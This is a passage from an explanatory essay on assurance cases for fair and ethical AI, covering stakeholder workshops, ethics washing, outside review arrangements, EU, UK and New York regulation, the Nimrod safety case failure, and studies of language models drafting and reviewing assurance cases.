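Users said whether each of the fictional developer's claims reassured or worried them, and what evidence they would expect. The professionals tried to build assurance cases for a system that advises a psychiatrist during a consultation. One group chose fair outcomes for patients as its goal. The other chose support for psychiatrists' professional judgement, because junior psychiatrists might find it hard to challenge the system. This second group proposed extra mentoring and psychiatrists' positive self-evaluations as evidence. The self-evaluations would be weak evidence, because a psychiatrist who deferred to the system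 without noticing would report no problem.

Neither group finished its assurance case. The Alan Turing Institute attributes this to lack of time, unfamiliarity with the method and the difficulty of reconciling so many perspectives. It expects only the first two to be easy to fix.

The users did not build cases, partly because the facilitators doubted the material would be accessible in the time available. The Institute's researchers later drew the patterns' attributes from the notes. So the people with the most at stake influenced what the patterns cover, but professionals decided how the argument is structured.

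### Who takes part, and what their consent is worth

Everyone in the user workshops had used a digital mental health technology or cared for someone who had. This made sense for learning about the technologies, but it left out people who could not or would not use them, even though exclusion was one of the participants' main worries. The workshops also included no one under 18, although participants were especially concerned about young people's privacy. The Alan Turing Institute admits to selection bias in its choice of universities and professionals, and treats its findings as exploratory.

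Choosing people at random would not solve the problem. If a group makes up 5% of patients, the chance that a random panel of 20 includes none of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A team therefore has to recruit small groups deliberately. The resulting panel can explain a harm, but the team needs a survey to learn how common it is. In a foreword to Burr and Powell's report, Cath Biddle of the charity Mind cites a survey of almost 2,000 people about NHS mental health support given by telephone or online. Of those surveyed, 63% would have preferred to meet someone in person and 23% felt worse after using the support, but 69% were glad not to travel. The workshops help to explain such figures.

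"Co-design" can also mean design by professionals alone. The Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes three draft patterns for digital twins as co-created with about 45 researchers and developers. One of these patterns is for safe and fair digital twins in infrastructure, but the description mentions no residents or passengers.

Consultation records, such as the minutes of the triage tool's patient panel, are direct evidence that people had a say, which is one part of fairness. They are much weaker evidence that the results are fair. A reviewer should look at what the consultation changed. Suppose patients raise 40 objections and the hospital accepts 31. If those 31 concern the wording of leaflets and the nine it rejects concern whether to use the tool, the patients had no influence over the main decision.

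Participants may also want incompatible things. One policy-maker in the workshops advised using goals such as "conform to GDPR", the data protection law, instead of more abstract ones. A case with that goal would leave out most of what the users said about class and exclusion. More discussion, using a procedure such as reflective equilibrium, might have moved the two sides closer. If discussion fails, somebody has to decide, and the case should record the objection, who overruled it and why, because reporting only the points of agreement would overstate the consent the team obtained.

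### Shared drafting in the TEA tool

The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* explains that several people can work on one case, and that the owner decides who may view, comment on or edit it. Each comment attaches to a single element, so a patient could question one item of evidence without responding to the whole case. Teams can also publish their cases and patterns for others to browse and adapt. According to the OECD's AI tools catalogue entry, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, users can also comment on public cases, and an organisation can instead run the software privately.

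These features make it easy to object, but they do not require anyone to answer. A hospital that uses the TEA tool could set a deadline for replies and adopt the Assurance 2.0 rule that a doubted claim counts as unsupported until somebody has investigated the doubt. It would also need another way for patients to object, such as a meeting or a telephone line, because many will never open an assurance case.

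### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of AI ethics complain of "ethics washing", in which an organisation talks publicly about ethics to cover bad conduct. An assurance case might be especially useful for this, because a diagram full of claims and evidence looks rigorous to people who have no time to check it.

Burr and Leslie first reply that people can misuse almost any tool, but they find this answer unsatisfying. Their better reply is that critics can see the gaps in an open argument. They also argue that the method rules out superficiality, because a team has to document how its actions support its claims at every stage of the project.

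But a company can publish the top of the diagram and withhold the evidence, or not publish an unfavourable case at all. The claim about superficiality also seems too strong, since a team can document every stage of a project without doing any of them well. A policy-maker at the workshops had seen many equality impact assessments that were "little more than a tickbox exercise".

Burr and Leslie cite critics who point out that a company can hide the truth by releasing a huge number of documents. They also worry that automated reporting could produce large amounts of paperwork while developers stop thinking about what it means. They agree with the philosopher Onora O'Neill that people need to be able to actively check one another's claims. They want independent auditors to examine evidence that a team cannot publish.

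Incentives are a harder problem. Developers told the Alan Turing Institute that business deadlines leave little time for ethics, and a researcher remarked that assurance might not be "in the interest of profit". The Institute concedes that it has no theory of how organisations would adopt the method. It suggests that public bodies could require an assurance case from companies that bid for contracts, which would give those companies a commercial reason to write one. But if buyers only checked that the document existed, they would encourage companies to treat it as a formality, as critics fear.

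### Three kinds of review

| | Self-assessment | Paid third party | Body with its own access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The team | The client and the reviewer, by contract | The reviewer |
| What the reviewer sees | Everything, including mistakes that nobody wrote down | What the client supplies | What the reviewer asks for, within its powers |
| Who controls publication | The team | Often the client | The reviewer, within legal limits |
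| Main weakness | The team wants the system to pass | The reviewer wants more work from the client | The reviewer may have few staff and little local knowledge |

In the earlier triage example, staff at a walk-in desk often left the breathing rate blank and somebody filled it in later. The hospital's own team could learn this by talking to the nurses. A paid auditor who received only the completed records would find nothing wrong. A regulator could demand the original readings, but only if it had reason to suspect that they differed from the completed records. Self-assessment is therefore worth having even when an outsider also reviews the case.

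Leading AI companies have recently given some outside evaluators more access than ordinary contractors get. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

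Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but examiners get their powers from the law, whereas the companies chose these evaluators and wrote the terms. The right to redact can also matter a great deal. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to tell readers about the removal.

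These evaluations concern the safety and capabilities of AI models, but a hospital could set similar terms for a review. It could let a patients' organisation choose the reviewer, give the reviewer the raw records, and redact only what would identify a patient.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, also includes emergency patient triage.

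The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed many of these duties. The current dates come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. In the table, a provider is an organisation that develops a system or puts its name to it, and a deployer is one that uses it.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
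| Data governance: use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Transparency to deployers: give instructions and enough information to interpret the output | Providers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Transparency to the public: tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |
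| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |

A provider may need to know people's ethnicity or health to examine data for bias, but data protection law restricts the processing of such data. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments to the AI Act do not oblige organisations to look for bias, but they let more of them process such data where it is strictly necessary for detecting it. An organisation outside the high-risk rules can therefore no longer cite the AI Act as a reason for not measuring a gap between groups.

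In the fundamental rights impact assessment, a deployer describes how it will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A public hospital would have to complete one before first using a triage tool, but a private employer with a hiring tool usually would not. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but the article does not require it.

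The format of the assessment is not yet settled. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft questionnaire for deployers. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, treats participation as a separate part of a method for EU-funded researchers, though the note is advice, not official guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports on a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Good results on privacy therefore cannot hide a serious risk of discrimination, as they could in an overall confidence score.

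In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomes the fact that these assessments were kept, but fears that letting deployers refer to their existing data protection assessments could become a shortcut. The fear is reasonable, because a hospital can handle patients' data lawfully and still use an AI system that overlooks poorer patients more often.

The Act does not require an assurance case. For most Annex III systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, though an authority may intervene. A provider could include a case in its technical documentation to explain why its data are representative enough, and a hospital could reuse parts of a fairness case in its impact assessment. But only conformity with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament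 reports that those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. Until the others are published, providers have more need to make their own argument for compliance, but they cannot be certain that an authority will accept it.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has relied on existing regulators and a voluntary market for assurance instead of a general AI law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out plans to improve the quality of that market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). It proposed a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for assurance professionals, and guidance on the information they need from their clients, and it announced an £11 million innovation fund. The government considered certifying individual professionals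 more promising at that stage than accrediting firms, because there were few settled standards for accrediting firms.

A code of ethics and better training may make paid reviewers more competent, but a voluntary scheme cannot force a company to hire them or give them its records. According to the roadmap, reviewers often struggle to obtain the information they need.

British practice already accepts assurance cases for AI but does not generally require them. The government's catalogue of assurance techniques includes an entry on ethical assurance, in which the Alan Turing Institute matches the method to the government's principles for AI regulation, including contestability and redress. An assurance case gives a patient something specific to contest, but she still needs someone with the power to uphold her objection. In the same entry, the Institute also warns that a case can take a lot of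 time and staff.

Health care is a partial exception, because NHS England's standards require a clinical safety case for health software. The makers of a triage tool, for example, have to argue that it is safe, but they have no equivalent duty to write a fairness case. A public hospital must still comply with the equality duty described earlier, and a fairness case would be a useful record of how it did so.

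### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside review of some hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help select candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier, but the client may pay for the audit.

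The main measurement is an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.6 and continue to use the tool. The audit does not measure whether the tool selects the right people or how it treats disabled or older candidates. The auditor may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

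Few employers seem to have published anything. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with a poor audit result therefore has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

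Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates rarely know why an employer rejected them, so complaints are a poor way to find breaches.

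New York neither requires an assurance case nor accepts one in place of the audit. Writing one could still help an employer, who would have to explain why the tool falls inside or outside the law, why a ratio of 0.6 is acceptable if that is the result, and what the employer has done about the groups the auditor left out.

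## Whether assurance cases work in practice: accidents, criticism and studies

Much of the debate over whether safety cases work goes back to one accident. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, finished refuelling in the air over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds, its crew received a fire warning and a warning of smoke or hydraulic mist. About six minutes later, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013) explains in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew could do nothing because the fire had started in a compartment that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

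### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official review of the accident and reported in 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his executive summary. The most likely cause was that fuel overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. Engineers had created the danger in stages by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

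A safety case should have revealed these flaws. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote one between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

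Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was weak evidence, because the aircraft were ageing and flying more missions. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

The fatal hazard was in the file, as number H73. Three organisations had a chance to deal with it:

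- BAE Systems left H73 both "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and deliberately did not tell the ministry how much work remained.
- The ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully and later graded H73 "Tolerable". The team's leader said afterwards that they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable", as Army Technology reports, and that a higher grade would have led to further action.
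- QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the air and ground crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed. At the end of the process, hazard H73 had a number, a grade and a signature, but only the underlying reports showed that nobody had properly assessed it.

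Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Authors argued that the equipment was safe when they should have asked what could make it unsafe, so he calls such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". Lord Cullen, who recommended safety cases after Piper Alpha, had already heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness said that audits "tended to chase paper trails".

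Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable and recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted shorter documents, written in-house with the help of front-line staff, and a new name, "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk. He also endorsed advice from Tim Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that a safety case should claim "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should say where the risks are not controlled. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still identifies the same problems in current practice, including confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and paperwork exercises, and offers a method for dealing with them.

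### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks better paperwork would not be enough. Her argument, as set out by Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, runs as follows:

1. It is always possible to argue that a system is safe, and to produce some evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe.
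2. People tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they have been asked to reach, and to interpret evidence in its favour. This is confirmation bias.
3. An engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe will therefore concentrate on the evidence that it is.
4. Regulators should not certify a system on the basis of such an argument.

Leveson also says that the Nimrod investigation placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. This is an overstatement. Haddon-Cave also blamed the design flaws, budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, and he blamed the incompetence of the Nimrod safety case rather than the use of safety cases. But the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" is a good example of her second step.

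Her alternative is to search for ways a system could cause harm, using System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Zhou and Chen adapted for ethical requirements. When analysts applied it to an American missile defence system, they found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. The result is impressive, though it comes from the method's inventor. Even with STPA, somebody has to decide when the remaining scenarios are acceptable and argue why. An engineer could make that argument in a safety case, using STPA's findings.

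Some of the replies to Leveson come from a mailing list for safety engineers. In one of them, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, White (2014), who has written several safety cases, accepts that an author sets out to argue that the system is safe, but says that "you can only make a claim that the evidence supports". This would stop an honest author from misusing evidence, but it would not make the author look for evidence that the system is unsafe.

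Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, cites a study finding that confirmation bias did not affect people's ability to detect logical fallacies. He also sees no systematic bias among the assessors he knows, and says that some companies present the same case for the same equipment both to regulators that require safety cases and to civil aviation regulators. These points help to defend reviewers more than authors. The problem with H73 was an unfinished analysis, which a reviewer could not have found by checking the argument for fallacies.

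Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, dismiss criticisms that assume engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. This concession is significant because all three work at York, where much of the method originated, and Habli helped write the PRAISE pattern.

### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Leveson (2011) objects to safety cases, a term that *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* reserves for arguments for why a system is safe. An author can instead use the eliminative style of argument mentioned earlier, which starts from the claim that the system is unsafe.

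BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars, has tried two ways of preparing assurance cases for the same product. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company prepared six conventional cases between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the outside auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers instead recorded their doubts and tried to eliminate them. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but the company had to make 13 formal requests to the certification body for time to correct others.

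One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit code for review. In earlier years, the authors had asked programmers whether they followed the rule. They had said yes, and a random audit had supported this. In 2018, the authors asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when someone had not followed it. Some programmers then said that colleagues did not always repeat the check after revising their code. This had worried them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

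Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes, but had not. His account supports Leveson's suspicion of conventional assurance cases, and also suggests a way to improve them without abandoning them. However, it is a company's account of its own product, with no comparison group. The engineers may have found more problems in 2018 partly because they looked harder, and Hobbs does not claim that customers had fewer accidents.

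The same change of question would be easy to make in a fairness case. If a hospital asks nurses whether they enter every patient's breathing rate, they will probably say yes. Asking when somebody last left it blank may reveal that this happens at the walk-in desk.

### What studies have measured

There is very little research on whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues call the evidence "poor" and warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy. Most of the evidence consists of opinions, descriptions of successful projects and before-and-after comparisons, such as the fall in offshore accidents described earlier.

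The main study of effectiveness is a 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, based on published literature and interviews. Habli and colleagues list the seven claims about assurance cases that it extracted:

- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They improve the allocation of responsibility.
- They organise information more effectively.
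- They address modern problems of certification.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They provide a practical, robust way to establish due diligence.

Most of these claims are about documents, responsibilities and approval. The first claim might cover safety, depending on what counts as success, but it is hard to test because anyone can call a failed case unsuitable. The interviews show what practitioners believe, and the reviewed literature contained very little systematic measurement. The review therefore cannot establish that assurance cases reduce harm.

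A trial would have to show more than that a safety case helps. It costs money that a company could spend on other safety work, so the useful comparison is with an alternative, such as a detailed prescriptive standard. Companies seldom publish their cases, and few would pay to assure the same system twice. Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose that 1% of systems have one under the alternative and 0.5% under a safety case. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of systems needed in each group is

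n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

An experiment on reviewers would be much cheaper. Researchers could plant one flaw in a case and ask some reviewers to assess the case in the usual way and others to argue against it. If the first group found the flaw 40% of the time and the second 60%, the experiment would need about 95 reviewers per group, by the same formula. The result would show which method is better at finding that kind of flaw, but not whether finding it prevents accidents.

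Researchers can also run experiments on the people who write safety arguments. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes one on whether the choice of notation influences an argument's structure. Hobbs later cited it as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias. Even if it does, a system may still be safe when the argument for it is biased, so this is another finding about documents rather than system safety.

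Habli and colleagues want researchers to study how safety cases affect people's work, starting by watching engineers. They suggest that writing cases by hand, which researchers often regard as a weakness, may be useful because it makes engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software did the writing.

### Why a bad ethical case may go unnoticed

The Nimrod safety case failed publicly, and a board of inquiry, an inquest and a two-year review followed. The review could examine 30 years of records and criticise individuals. An unfair system, by contrast, may never cause an event that leads anyone to examine its assurance case.

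Suppose 200 patients from a city's poorest districts deteriorate in a year, and the hospital's triage tool misses 30% of them, compared with 20% of deteriorating patients from elsewhere. It misses 60 of the 200, which is 20 more than it would at the lower rate. Each miss looks like an ordinary mistake because the tool misses people from every district, and nobody can identify the 20 whom a fairer tool would have found. The patients and their families therefore have no reason to suspect discrimination.

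Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people assurance while hiding problems. Ethical assurance may be more prone to this because the people doing it are less likely to find out when they are wrong. An engineer may eventually see a valve fail after wrongly calling it safe, whereas a team that wrongly calls its tool fair may hear of no problems and take that as confirmation.

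In one respect, though, fairness is easier to check than safety, because aircraft accidents are rare and the triage tool makes thousands of decisions a year. If 800 patients from the other districts also deteriorate, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, so a true gap of 10 would probably show up in a single year's data. The hospital would need to record each patient's district and outcome accurately, and someone would have to compare the districts. Without group data, the hospital could use the tool for decades, as the RAF did with the Nimrod, without learning whether it was fair.

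The examples of ethical assurance described earlier do not yet test the method. The diabetes tool and Project Bluebird's twin were still research projects, and the study of Dora did not report whether any hospital changed its plans. To test the method properly, researchers would need cases that outsiders had challenged before deployment, and records of what then happened to the people affected.

### Cases written by language models

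Language models can now draft assurance cases. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared cases written by people with cases generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used two earlier collections, matched each human-written element to the most similar machine-written one, and checked whether the two versions linked the elements in the same way.

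| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Cases by people / by GPT-4o | 2 / 32 | 5 / 185 |
| Human-written elements with a match | 99% | 75% |
| Average similarity of the text (1 = identical) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Agreement on links (F1 score, 1 = perfect) | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that GPT-4o captures the content of a case more reliably than its structure. The result for structure is more convincing, because their definition of a match sets no minimum similarity, so the high percentages for content may partly reflect how many elements GPT-4o wrote. The low scores for links matter because the links make up the argument. A case could contain the right claims and evidence but attach a test report to a claim it does not support. However, GPT-4o supplied the links in response to a separate, later prompt, and two human authors would also link some elements differently.

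They also trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of case apart. The best correctly classified 97% of a test set of 61 machine-written and 11 human-written cases, with an F1 score of 0.98. But a classifier that called every case machine-written would have been right 85% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.92. Also, 39 of the study's 46 human-written cases came from a collection of drone safety arguments in a different format, with no machine-written equivalents, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise that format or the subject of drones. Machine-written cases probably have a different structure, but a regulator could not yet rely on such a classifier to detect them.

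A missing link between a claim and its evidence is easier to detect than a wrong one. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes having a language model draft the argument and ordinary software check it against fixed rules. The software rejects any claim that has no evidence from an approved source, unless the author marks it as an assumption for a person to approve. Moghaddam illustrates the design with worked examples but has not tested it on real users. Such a rule might have stopped the Nimrod team from claiming that it had dealt with hazards it had left open, but it would not have stopped anyone from grading H73 "Tolerable" and citing an approved document that said so.

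### Cases reviewed by language models

A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so reviewers may be tempted to check its presentation rather than its argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and used these in prompts asking four language models to review cases from health care, the car industry and computing. They measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

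The models identified some real weaknesses, but their reviews also contained some fabricated claims and some comments too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. Newer models have replaced all four and would probably write better reviews, but coherence and informativeness are poor measures of whether a reviewer finds important flaws. QinetiQ could have sent the ministry a coherent and informative review of the Nimrod case without noticing H73. A better test, for both models and people, would be to plant known flaws in assurance cases and check whether reviewers find them.

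A model given only the assurance case also has no information about what the case omits. It could suggest useful doubts to investigate, but people would have to supply the answers. At QNX, for example, the information about the code checks came from programmers who had never written it down.

### The price of an empty case

Language models reduce the cost of writing an assurance case much more than the cost of checking whether its claims are true. Suppose an honest fairness case costs £100,000, with £80,000 spent on tests and consultation and £20,000 on writing. A team that skips the tests and consultation can produce a case that looks similar for £20,000. If a language model cuts the cost of writing to £1,000, the honest case becomes 19% cheaper, while the one without tests or consultation becomes 95% cheaper.

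If language models can draft assurance cases, a well-organised case becomes weaker evidence that the team behind it was careful. If 90% of careful teams but only 30% of careless teams used to produce one, seeing it would have raised a reviewer's confidence that the team was careful from 50% to 75%. If language models let 90% of careless teams produce one too, the reviewer's confidence would stay at 50%. This makes ethics washing easier, but the team need not intend to deceive anyone. A team with a deadline may accept a fluent draft and never do the thinking that Habli and colleagues suggest may be the main benefit of writing a safety case.

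Reviewers can respond by spending less time on the argument's presentation and more on its sources. One approach is to pick ten claims at random, open the original records and talk to the people who made them. If 40% of the claims have nothing adequate behind them, the same proportion as the hazards that BAE left open, the chance that all ten will look sound is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This check works whether a person or a language model wrote the case. It would not reveal a hazard or a group of patients missing from the case, so the reviewer also has to talk to people who did not help write it.
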